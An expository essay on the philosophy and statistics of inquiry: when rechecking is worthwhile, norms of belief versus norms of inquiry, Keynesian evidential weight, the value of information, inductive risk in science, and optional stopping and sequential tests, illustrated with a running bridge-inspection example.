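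Friedman, by contrast, thinks that a person who rechecks something reopens the question and suspends judgment until she has settled it. Part of her evidence is that it would be odd to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious: who won it?" Woodard replies that this view is unfair to careful people. Suppose two students know the answers to the same exam questions, but only the better-prepared one has time to check her work. If checking suspends her knowledge, she knows less than her classmate while she checks.

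There is also a puzzle about what someone could gain by inquiring into something she knows. If she may use everything she knows, she can reason "the door is locked, therefore the door is locked" and stop there. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, answers that it often makes sense to inquire without using all of one's knowledge. Suppose that Florian wants to check whether his excellent coffee scales still work. If he knows that his beans weigh 24 grams only because the scales say so, he can't use that knowledge to confirm the reading. He has to use other scales, even if they are less reliable, because they might give a different reading. Weatherson also describes an inspector who makes a random check on a place he inspected a few days ago. He knows that everything there is working, but random checks are useful only if inspectors carry them out even when they have such knowledge.

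This seems to show that checking can be worthwhile for someone who already knows the answer, though it doesn't settle whether she still knows it while she checks. That question matters less for deciding when to stop. Woodard, Friedman and Willard-Kyle all allow that a person with enough evidence to know something may sometimes look again.

They also agree that checking can go on too long. Friedman imagines someone who turns off the stove, looks at the dial, looks again, feels the burner, calls a neighbour, and then calls a friend because the neighbour might not be trustworthy. Each check may improve her evidence, but Friedman thinks something is wrong with incessant checking besides the wasted time. On her account, the checker suspends judgment at the start of every round, so she keeps giving up her belief that the stove is off without finding any evidence against it.

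Sometimes a person has a good reason to reopen a question. Suppose the inspector learns from a trustworthy colleague that her lamp is too weak to show fine cracks. Unlike the stove checker, she now has evidence that she may have misjudged what she saw, although it isn't evidence that any joint is cracked. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* defends the principle that anyone who receives strong enough evidence of this kind ought to double-check.

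### Norms of belief and norms of inquiry

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that ordinary rules about belief conflict with what inquirers have to do. "Zetetic" means "related to inquiry". Her example is a person in the window business who stands outside Grand Central Station in New York and spends an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To get the count right, she has to ignore almost everything else that she could learn on a busy street. The argument goes as follows:

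1. If someone has excellent evidence for a claim, she is permitted to form a belief in it.
2. If someone wants to answer a question, she ought to take the necessary means to answering it.
3. To count the windows in time, the counter has to keep her attention on them.
4. She can't do this and also form all the other beliefs for which she has excellent evidence, such as beliefs about the passers-by.
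5. If someone ought to do one thing, she isn't permitted to do something else that is incompatible with it.
6. So the counter isn't permitted to form some of the beliefs that, by the first premise, she is permitted to form.
7. The first two premises are both epistemic norms, meaning norms for people who want knowledge and understanding. Epistemic norms therefore contradict each other.

The argument also works if the first premise is about coming to know things rather than forming beliefs. If people are *required* to believe what their evidence supports, the conflict is worse, because the person counting must violate one of the two norms.

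One could weaken the second premise, so that the counter must either take the means to answering her question or stop wanting the answer. Friedman thinks this helps little when the counter has an excellent reason to want it. She is inclined instead to give up the first premise and say that people are often, but not always, permitted to believe what their excellent evidence supports. She admits that this is uncomfortable. Suppose a diner should be working out her share of the bill, but instead overhears that someone at the next table had 28 people over for Thanksgiving. The diner now knows this, and it seems that if she knows it, her belief is justified, and that if it is justified, she was permitted to form it. Friedman has to deny one of those steps.

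In *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, Arianna Falbo (2023) rejects the seventh claim instead. She thinks norms of inquiry are practical norms, like those for any other activity with a goal. A gardener who wants lush vegetables ought to water them, but nobody concludes there is a special horticultural kind of "ought". Falbo also borrows Sophie Horowitz's example that people inquire better when they aren't hungry. If every norm that helps an inquirer were epistemic, there could be epistemic reasons to eat a sandwich. If the second premise is practical, the counter faces a familiar kind of conflict, like that of a mother who has strong evidence that her son committed a crime but would be miserable if she believed it.

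Christoph Kelp has a possible answer to the gardening example. A person can water plants for many reasons, but she can't inquire without trying to find something out. He argues that an activity with a built-in aim, such as inquiry or chess, has its own norms. Falbo replies that archery, baseball and snooker also have built-in aims, and that recognising a separate kind of normativity for each would be excessive.

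Falbo seems right about the sandwich, which only helps Coco concentrate, but it is less clear that the field guide belongs in the same category, because it supplies evidence for her belief about the bird. Calling the second premise practical removes the contradiction but doesn't settle what the counter should do. As Friedman notes, practical norms would then often forbid people to form beliefs that epistemic norms permit. Similarly, even if examining 12 joints justifies the bridge inspector in believing that the bridge is sound, she still has to decide whether to examine a thirteenth, and on Falbo's view that decision is practical.

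### The weight of evidence

None of these norms measures *how much* evidence a person has. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this problem in chapter 6 of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), though he wrote that he was unsure how important it was. He called the amount of relevant evidence behind a conclusion its weight. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, but it always increases the weight.

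If a laboratory has tossed a coin many thousands of times and established that it is fair, the probability that the next toss will land heads is 1/2. The probability is also 1/2 for a slightly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, if nobody knows which side the bend favours. But there is a great deal of evidence behind that figure for the first coin and hardly any for the second. Keynes made the same point with two urns of black and white balls, one known to hold equal numbers of each and the other holding them in unknown proportions.

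The difference shows when someone tosses each coin ten times and gets eight heads. The probability of heads for the first coin hardly changes. For the bent coin, a person who started by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now put the probability of heads at (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. If she had already seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of the bent coin, she would still have put the probability at 1/2 before the ten new tosses, and they would have raised it only to 509/1,012, or about 50.3%. Those first 1,000 tosses would have greatly increased the weight of her evidence without changing the probability.

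Woodard gives an everyday example of why someone might want this. Sam remembers packing a small bottle of sriracha on Monday and is 90% confident that he did. On Thursday he checks his bag so that he won't feel the need to check again before he leaves on Saturday. One benefit is resilience, which means that new evidence is less likely to change his mind.

A person's evidence can gain weight while her probability becomes less resilient, so resilience does not always show that she has enough evidence. Suppose she learns that the bent coin came from a box in which half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails. She has more relevant evidence than before, and the probability of heads is still 1/2. But a single toss will now move it to 0 or 1, whereas before she learned about the box, one head would have moved it only to 2/3.

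Keynes asked whether people ought to make the weight of their evidence as great as possible, and found no clear principle for how far to go. Each relevant observation adds weight, so someone who considered only weight would have no reason to stop until there was nothing left to observe. Weight is also hard to measure. Evidence from 21 joints has more weight than evidence from the first 12 of them, because it includes that evidence. But Keynes thought it is often impossible to compare the weights of two bodies of evidence that don't overlap, such as 12 joints and an engineer's report on the steel. He also saw that at some point more information isn't worth the trouble of getting it, but that point can't be found from weight alone.

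Courts can't leave a question open, because they have to decide cases. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, and the only evidence against him is that he was there. In many civil cases a claimant wins if her claim is more probable than not, and the probability that this man didn't pay is 50.1%. Even so, it seems wrong for him to lose. The figure rests on almost no evidence about him in particular, since nobody has asked for his ticket or questioned the person at the gate.

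In *The Burdens of Proof*, the legal scholar Dale Nance (2016) develops Keynes's idea into a separate requirement that there must be enough evidence, in addition to its favouring one side strongly enough. For Nance, there is enough when adding more would no longer be worthwhile, given what evidence is reasonably available. He would mostly have judges enforce this by making the parties produce the evidence, so that jurors can concentrate on which side it favours. The organisers would have to explain why they brought no evidence about the man's ticket. If a fire had destroyed the ticket records, the lack of evidence would count less against the organisers.

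This answers Keynes by letting the required weight of evidence vary from case to case. It works well for courts, partly because the law already determines who loses when the evidence is poor. The bridge inspector may not have such a rule. If a flood has put the other 28 joints out of reach, her 12 joints may be all the evidence she can reasonably get, but someone still has to decide whether to keep the bridge closed until the water goes down.

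## What further evidence is worth

If a flood has put most of a bridge's joints out of reach, keeping the bridge closed until the water goes down is also a choice, and it has downsides. To decide whether to wait, the owner can estimate how much seeing the other joints would improve his decision. The value of the information is this expected improvement, before he subtracts what he loses by getting it.

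### One test of a bridge

Suppose that the owner of another bridge thinks it 70% probable that the bridge is sound. On a scale that covers everything he cares about, opening it gains 100 if it is sound and loses 150 if it isn't. Keeping it closed yields 0. If he opens it now, he can expect:

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

This is better than 0, so if he can't learn anything more he should open the bridge. But he could first order a load test, which gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the bridge is sound or not. The table shows the chance of each combination of bridge condition and test result, and what opening the bridge would contribute to his expectation.

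| Test result | Bridge sound | Bridge unsound | Contribution from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ("sound") | 0.63 | 0.03 | 63 − 4.5 = 58.5 |
| Negative ("unsound") | 0.07 | 0.27 | 7 − 40.5 = −33.5 |

He should open the bridge after a positive result and keep it closed after a negative one, which gets him 0. Testing first is therefore worth 58.5, and the test itself is worth 58.5 − 25, or 33.5. There is a 7% chance that the test will make him keep a sound bridge closed, but this matters less than the 27% chance that it will stop him from opening an unsound one.

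No evidence about the bridge could be worth more than 45 to him. If he could find out for certain whether it was sound, he would expect 70, which is 45 more than he expects from opening the bridge now.

Suppose the test is positive. The probability that the bridge is sound is now 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. He could order a second test whose errors are independent of the first's. Since the two are equally accurate, a negative result would cancel the positive one and return the probability to 70%, at which he would still open the bridge. He would open it whatever the second test showed, so that test is worth nothing to him, even though a 5% chance remains that the bridge is unsound.

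### Free evidence

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Utility measures how much she values an outcome. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all her evidence to one based on only part of it, if both are correct for the evidence they use.

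The proof is short. For each possible result of looking, the reasoner can find the act that is best given that result. If that result comes up, this act will be at least as good as the one she would have chosen without looking. Since this holds for every result, it also holds on average. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is what act *j* contributes to her expectation when the result is *k*, then:

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

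For the bridge, the left side is 58.5 + 0, because the owner can pick the better act for each result. The right side is 58.5 − 33.5, because he has to pick one act for both. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state does at least as well as one that has to impose a single regime on the whole country. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the result.

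Others had reached the same idea earlier. Torsell shows that the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version in an unpublished note, "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", apparently as an answer to Keynes. If so, the answer gives weight a modest role, because adding weight to her evidence helps a decision-maker only if it might change what she does.

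People also inquire out of curiosity, like Coco with her cuckoo. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) describes Graham Oddie's version of the theorem, which covers such inquiries. In this version, gathering evidence never lowers the accuracy a person expects her degrees of belief to have, and very often raises it.

Good's reasoner is ideal in several ways, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out:

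- Looking must not change what she is looking at. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to make sure that it is. A load test that might crack a weak bridge has the same problem.
- She must be certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He would do better not to look.
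- The value she puts on an act must not depend on what her choosing it would reveal about the world. Suppose someone who is good at predicting choices has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. On a theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, you should take only the closed box, because taking it alone is good evidence that the money is there. But if you looked inside first, you would then take both, and your taking both is evidence that the box is empty. A follower of this theory would refuse a free look.

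Ahmed and Salow add a less exotic counterexample. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and a person who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if she wins. Before looking, she should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand was, so she should prefer not to look.

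The example assumes that she can't tell exactly what her own evidence is, since otherwise she could work out the position from it. Ahmed and Salow admit that this assumption is disputed. The example also depends on how she spreads her confidence over the three positions, because she would bet correctly if the glance made her 80% confident in the middle one. Still, it shows that "look first if it's free" is less obvious than it sounds.

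Where Good's assumptions do hold, stopping is never better than looking at more free evidence, and the two are equally good only if the evidence is worth nothing. So stopping can be better only if the evidence isn't free. Ahmed and Salow note that free evidence must take no time and use up no opportunities, as well as require no money, so very little evidence is free. Even the inspector standing next to the thirteenth joint needs a minute to look at it.

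### Peirce and Simon on when to stop

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made cost part of the theory of inquiry in an 1879 note on the economy of research. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) describes the note as the first known use of modern economic methods on a problem about scientific knowledge. Wible's *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (1994) treats it as a model of how scientists should choose between research projects.

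Peirce gives the main idea without mathematics in *§23. Economy of Research* (put online by Textlog in 2004). As information becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster, so at some point more information is no longer worth its cost. For example, a scientist who averages independent measurements needs four times as many to halve her typical error. If she has 100, the first halving takes 300 more and the next another 1,200.

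An investigation also takes resources away from other investigations. Peirce advises starting with the study that yields the most for the resources it uses, continuing until starting another would yield as much, and then carrying both forward together. He thought this mattered because, as he complains in a lecture manuscript transcribed at FromThePage, there is an "overwhelming flood" of proposed hypotheses, each of which takes a great deal of resources to verify. On this view, a scientist can be right to leave a question even when more evidence would still be useful.

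A further piece of evidence can add more value than the one before it, though Peirce thought it plain that the value of information rises more and more slowly. After one positive test, a second test on its own is worth nothing to the bridge's owner. But if he could follow a negative second result with a third test, the plan would be worth about 4.6 before costs, because two negative results would persuade him to keep the bridge closed. If he stops whenever the next test isn't worth its price, he may stop too early. He has to compare whole plans for gathering evidence, as statisticians do when they design sequential tests.

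Estimating what further evidence is worth can be a lot of work. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice" instead, meaning they settle for something good enough. They set a standard, called an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. They may raise the level if good options turn up easily and lower it if they don't.

Suppose someone selling a house gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and pays £2,000 for each day of advertising. To maximise her expected proceeds, she should accept the first offer of at least £280,000, since at that level another day's search would on average gain exactly what it costs. A satisficer who had decided that £280,000 was good enough would behave in the same way. The satisficer doesn't need to know the range of offers or do the calculation,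 but might instead have picked £295,000 and waited for weeks.

An inquirer can satisfice too, for instance by stopping once she is 95% confident. The bridge's owner would then stop after one positive test, which matches the result of the calculation. But whether 95% is a sensible level depends on what he stands to lose.

### The same evidence with more at stake

Suppose the bridge also carries the town's water main, so that opening it when it is unsound would lose the owner 300 instead of 150. The tests are as accurate as before, and after one positive result the probability that the bridge is sound is still about 95%. But the owner must now be 75% confident that it is sound, up from 60%, before opening it is better than keeping it closed.

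A negative second test would return him to 70%. Opening the bridge at 70% now has an expected value of −20, so he would keep it closed and save 20. After one positive result, the chance that a second test will be negative is about 13.6%, so the test is worth about 2.7. If it costs 2 and there is time for only one more, he should order it, though he should have refused it when the possible loss was 150.

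A larger possible loss can make further testing less valuable. Suppose the first test had been negative, lowering the probability that the bridge is sound to about 21%. With a possible loss of 150, a second test was worth about 6.6, because a positive result would have raised the probability back to 70%, enough for him to open the bridge. With a possible loss of 300, 70% isn't enough, so the second test is worth nothing. The larger loss therefore gives him a reason to retest after a positive result but removes his reason to retest after a negative one.

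### Scientists and value judgments

The owner knows what he stands to lose, but a scientist often doesn't know who will use her results. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that she has to consider the cost of mistakes anyway. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
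2. A scientist accepts a hypothesis if and only if she can give it a probability and decides that this probability is high enough.
3. Deciding whether it is high enough presupposes value judgments.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner thought that any satisfactory account of scientific method must include the first premise. The second holds because nobody ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. For the third, Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. People should demand more confidence about the drug because a mistake would be far worse. According to Henschen, the philosopher Carl Hempel called the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true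 one "inductive risk".

Rudner wanted a stronger argument than the usual ones, such as that scientists' values affect which problems they study. Defenders of value-free science could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, but they can't say this about accepting a hypothesis. Rudner didn't claim that scientists always notice their value judgments, but he thought they should, because otherwise they make them haphazardly.

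Jeffrey (1956) rejects the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. If a scientist accepts the hypothesis once and for all, her decision is wrong for the doctor's purpose, and if she rejects it, her decision is wrong for the vet's. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for every less serious use. Jeffrey concludes that she should give both of them the hypothesis's probability and let them decide what to do.

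Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to determine that the probability is 95% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 95%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. A person can be 95% confident of something without having accepted any claim about her own confidence, so his answer works fairly well for what a scientist thinks. It works less well for what she writes, because she has to put some figure in her report. Jeffrey considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

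Even if Jeffrey is right about reporting, his scientist still has to decide when to stop testing. After one positive test, an engineer could tell the bridge's owner that there is a 95% chance it is sound and leave the decision to him. But whether she should run a second test before reporting depends on whether he would lose 150 or 300 from a mistake. She could ask him, or let him order more tests after reading her report. Either way, somebody has to judge, before the testing ends, how bad a mistake would be. This leaves open who should make that judgment.

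Heather Douglas thinks these judgments come up even earlier. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. After an industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s, Maine relaxed its water-quality standards. A pathologist who counts too many doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless regulation, while counting too few may make regulation too weak. She has to classify the slides before anyone can calculate a probability from them.

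One could ask a scientist to record how unsure she is about each slide and carry that uncertainty through to the final result. Douglas replies that scientists often can't estimate it. For example, researchers who study causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows how unreliable. Douglas adds that a scientist must also judge whether her estimate of the uncertainty is good enough, which is Rudner's objection again. Douglas writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics haven't addressed this objection, but Jeffrey did so briefly.

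The practical problem seems more serious than the regress. A pathologist could say she is 60% sure a slide shows cancer, but if experts disagree about what should count as cancer, the figure is hard to interpret. Douglas limits her claim to science that people use to make decisions, especially in public policy. She also accepts that values matter little where there is hardly any uncertainty or where nobody could foresee the consequences of a mistake.

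None of this entitles a scientist to believe what she would like to be true. When the possible loss rose from 150 to 300, the owner needed more confidence to open the bridge, but the test results still gave him the same confidence that it was sound. Douglas likewise insists that values and evidence are different, even though scientists need values to decide whether a description is accurate enough.

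### Possibilities nobody has listed

The owner's calculation requires a list of every possibility, the probability of each, and the accuracy of the test. Pettigrew likewise assumes a finite set of possibilities that the person already has in mind. Suppose the river has washed away the ground under one of the bridge's piers and nobody has thought of this. A diver might find the damage, but the owner can't work out what sending one is worth. He could reserve some probability for "something else", but he would still have to guess how likely a diver is to find it and what he would do if the diver did.

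Calculating what further evidence is worth also takes time. An inquirer who tries to work out whether that calculation is worth doing needs a second calculation, and he could ask the same question about that one.

David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) is about reasoners with these limits. According to a symposium on the book at Syndicate, Thorstad thinks that whether an inquiry is rational should depend partly on the reasoner's limited abilities and on the time and effort that thinking takes. Quick rules of thumb can then be rational in environments that suit them. One of his examples is anchoring, in which a person starts from a rough figure and adjusts it as she learns more. If she stops adjusting early, she may be sensibly giving up some accuracy to save effort.

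The bridge's owner could test once and do what the result suggests. If he stands to lose 150, this rule earns him 58.5, while the best plan that allows a second test earns 60.75 before he pays for that test. If he stands to lose 300, the rule earns 54 and the best plan earns 55.8. The rule requires no calculation and does nearly as well as the best plan in both cases. But if the test were right only 60% of the time and he stood to lose 150, the rule would earn him 24, slightly less than the 25 he would expect from opening the bridge without testing it.

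Thorstad holds that the value of an inquiry depends on the good it promotes, which includes knowledge and understanding as well as practical benefits. In the Syndicate symposium, Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiry also has standards of its own. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but someone who does it can still weigh the evidence well or badly. Thorstad replies that an inquiry can be good *as an inquiry*, but that this doesn't mean anyone ought to carry it out. This seems right, and it means that an inquiry can be careful and still go on longer than it should.

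Z Quanbeck raises a harder problem, that Thorstad's account of how people should inquire is too demanding to vindicate many apparent biases. If people ought to inquire in whatever way has the best results, a shortcut that is merely easy and fairly accurate may not be good enough. People also can't always tell whether a shortcut suits their situation. If the owner doesn't know whether the load test is right 90% or 60% of the time, he doesn't know whether to follow his rule. To find out, he would have to check the test's results on other bridges, including some that passed and later turned out to be unsound.

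## Stopping rules in statistics

A bridge owner could find out how reliable a load test is by comparing its past results with what later happened to the bridges. He has to decide how many bridges to look up, and may be tempted to check the tally after each one and stop as soon as the test looks clearly better than guesswork. This is an example of optional stopping, the practice of deciding whether to collect more data after looking at what has already been collected.

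### Looking more than once

Optional stopping causes the most trouble for significance tests. In such a test, a researcher starts with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. She calculates a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as hers if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below 5%, she calls the result significant. When there is no effect and she tests only once, at a sample size she fixed in advance, she has a 5% chance of a false positive.

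Suppose she instead tests halfway through and again at the end, and stops the first time the p-value is below 5%. If there is no effect, she has a 5% chance of stopping halfway. Otherwise she continues, and may get a false positive at the end. Her total risk of a false positive is about 8%. It would be 9.75% if the second test used only new data, but half of its data were already in the first test. If she stops early on a false positive, she never collects the later data that might have corrected it.

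Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published tables of this effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for tests at equal intervals, and the stricter threshold that brings the overall risk back to 5%:

| Number of looks | False positives, testing at 5% each time | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
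| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 100 looks at the 5% level, the risk of a false positive is 37%. With 1,000 it is 53%, and a researcher who never gives up is certain to get one eventually. More data bring her estimate of the effect closer to zero, but the test measures its distance from zero in standard errors, which also shrink. Each time her data grow 100-fold, the earlier data make up only 1% of the total, so she gets a nearly fresh 5% chance of a false positive, and if she never stops, she gets an unlimited number of these chances.

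Peeking at the data during a study raises the risk of a false positive more than researchers have often thought. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), a book chapter by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, cites a calculation by three psychologists about a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after each new one. She finds a false effect 22% of the time. A more cautious rule may not help enough. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which is about online experiments, considers a user who accepts a significant result only if she also has enough data according to a sample-size calculator. She enters the effect seen so far, which is likely to be exaggerated when the result is significant. After 10,000 observations, her risk of a false positive is still more than twice the 5% she intended.

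### Nine heads and three tails

Correcting for repeated looks makes the p-value depend on what the researcher planned to do. Suppose she tests whether a coin favours heads and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. If she planned 12 tosses, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives at least 9 heads in 12, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If she planned to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin takes at least 12 tosses to reach it. This happens when the first 11 tosses include no more than two tails, which has a probability of 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the 0.05 level, the result is significant under the second plan but not under the first.

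Many statisticians find this absurd. Suppose two students toss the coin together, one silently intending to make 12 tosses and the other to stop at the third tail. The third tail comes on the 12th toss, so both stop then, having seen the same results. It is hard to see how their private intentions could be evidence about the coin.

The likelihood principle turns this intuition into a general claim. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. If *p* is the coin's probability of heads, the likelihoods under the two plans are:

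- 12 tosses: 220 × *p*⁹(1 − *p*)³
- until the third tail: 55 × *p*⁹(1 − *p*)³

The numbers 220 and 55 count the orders in which the tosses could have come, and there are fewer under the second plan because the last toss has to be a tail. Each number cancels out when the probability of the data under one value of *p* is divided by their probability under another. Under either plan, the data are 4.46 times as probable if *p* is 0.7 as if the coin is fair. According to the likelihood principle, ratios like this contain all the evidence in the data about *p*.

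The statisticians George Barnard, Allan Birnbaum and Leonard Savage and their colleagues first named the principle in print in 1962. Anyone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem already follows it, because the theorem multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If she first thought a fair coin and a 0.7 coin equally likely, she should now be about 82% confident in 0.7 under either plan. In 1963, Savage and two co-authors concluded that it is entirely proper to collect data until one has proved the point or run out of patience, as *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* reports.

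Birnbaum tried to persuade people who don't use Bayes' theorem that 9 heads and 3 tails are the same evidence about *p* under either plan. Suppose the researcher flips another coin to choose between the two plans, then carries out the one chosen. Birnbaum's first premise was that only the plan she uses matters to her evidence. His second was that she loses no evidence by reducing her data to a summary that keeps everything relevant to *p*. In the combined experiment, which includes the coin flip, such a summary can leave out which plan produced the 9 heads and 3 tails, because the two likelihoods are proportional. The two results are therefore equivalent within the combined experiment by the second premise, and outside it by the first.

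Mayo considers this argument unsound. Roughly, she objects that the first premise requires judging a result by the plan the researcher used, while the second requires judging it by the whole combined experiment, and that a researcher can't do both. Birnbaum himself later gave up the likelihood principle because it gave no control over how often people reach mistaken conclusions. But the matter isn't settled, since the philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new proof of the principle in 2014.

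### The reply from error rates

Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have found it false if it were false. A researcher who keeps sampling until her result is significant will find an "effect" whether or not there is one, so finding one does little to rule out chance. To judge how severe a test was, a reader has to know what the researcher would have done if the data had come out differently, including when she would have stopped sampling.

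This also suggests an answer to the example of the two students. If the third tail had come on the tenth toss, one of them would have wanted to stop and the other to go on. On Mayo's view, their plans matter because the two procedures have different chances of error, even though both happened to end at the twelfth toss.

Armitage put a similar point to Savage at a meeting in 1959. He said that people are misled if they don't know that an investigator kept sampling until the data departed far enough from his hypothesis. He added that Bayesians seem to have the same problem. Suppose a Bayesian is estimating an average and starts by treating every value as equally likely. Her 95% interval is then the same as the conventional one, so if she keeps sampling until it excludes zero, it eventually will, even if the true average is zero.

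Savage answered with a different case, in which there are only two hypotheses and the researcher has named both in advance. The chance of ever getting data that favour the false one by a factor of *r* is then at most 1/*r*. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, Mayo calls this a "sleight of hand" because Armitage had raised a different case. Neither side persuaded the other. When the statistician Anscombe (1963) reviewed Armitage's book on sequential medical trials, he rejected its whole point of view and described his own review as "statistical polemic thinly disguised as a book review".

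Savage did change the example, but his answer shows that much of the danger comes from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the result. If a coin is fair, a researcher can't make the evidence for 0.7 as strong as she likes by tossing for longer, because the ratio will usually fall. But she can always wait for a result that looks strange and then pick the hypothesis that fits it best. In one of her calculations of the Bayes factor, the ratio Bayesians use to compare two hypotheses, Mayo compares the null hypothesis with the best-fitting alternative. Ignoring the stopping rule is much safer than her examples suggest if the researcher fixed the alternative beforehand, but it isn't safe at all if she reports an ordinary p-value.

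### Wald's test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald devised a test for quality control that lets an inspector watch the results as they come in and still control her errors. The test tracks a likelihood ratio. Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 0.7 probability of heads. The ratio starts at 1. Each head multiplies it by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The inspector decides the coin is biased if the ratio reaches an upper bound *A*, decides it is fair if the ratio falls to a lower bound *B*, and otherwise tosses again. In practice people often add logarithms instead of multiplying, so the test statistic is a running sum, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes it.

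The bounds come from the error rates she is willing to accept. Let α be the probability that she chooses 0.7 when the coin is fair, and β the probability that she chooses "fair" when it is 0.7. Every sequence of tosses that ends at the upper bound is at least *A* times as probable for the 0.7 coin as for the fair one. Adding up all these sequences gives:

1 − β ≥ *A*α, so *A* ≤ (1 − β)/α

Every sequence that ends at the lower bound is at most *B* times as probable for the 0.7 coin, so:

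β ≤ *B*(1 − α), so *B* ≥ β/(1 − α)

Wald set both bounds equal to these limits, which would be exact if the ratio always landed on a bound instead of jumping past it. For error rates of 5% and 20%, *A* is 0.8/0.05, or 16, and *B* is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21.

Nine straight heads end the test, since they bring the ratio to 20.7, while eight bring it only to 14.8. Four straight tails end it in favour of the fair coin, with a ratio of 0.13, while three leave it at 0.216, just above the lower bound. After 9 heads and 3 tails the ratio is 4.46, so unless the nine heads all came first, the inspector has to keep tossing. Four more heads in a row would take the ratio to 17.1 and end the test in favour of 0.7, while it would take six more tails in a row to end it in favour of the fair coin.

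The actual error rates, calculated from the possible sequences, are about 4.7% and 16%. These are slightly lower than she asked for because the ratio usually jumps past a bound. The test takes an average of 18 tosses if the coin is fair and 26 if it is biased. If she fixed the number of tosses in advance, she would need 37 to keep her error rates within 5% and 20%. Wald's test sometimes takes more than 37 tosses, but its average is much lower because a strongly one-sided run ends it early.

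### When Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule

Wald's test also illustrates the Bayesian claim that optional stopping does Bayesians no harm. Suppose someone tests 1,000 fair coins and 1,000 coins with a 0.7 probability of heads. About 841 of the biased coins and 47 of the fair ones will end at the upper bound, or about 18 biased coins for every fair one. The likelihood ratio at that bound is always between 16 and 22.4. So a Bayesian who started with even odds and multiplied them by the ratio would have about the right confidence, even though she stopped because the ratio was high.

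Jeffrey Rouder argued for this in 2014 by simulating experiments on a computer. The null hypothesis was true in some and false in others, and the results so far determined when each experiment ended. He then grouped the experiments by their final odds. In the group that ended with odds of ten to one for a hypothesis, that hypothesis was true about ten times as often as its rival.

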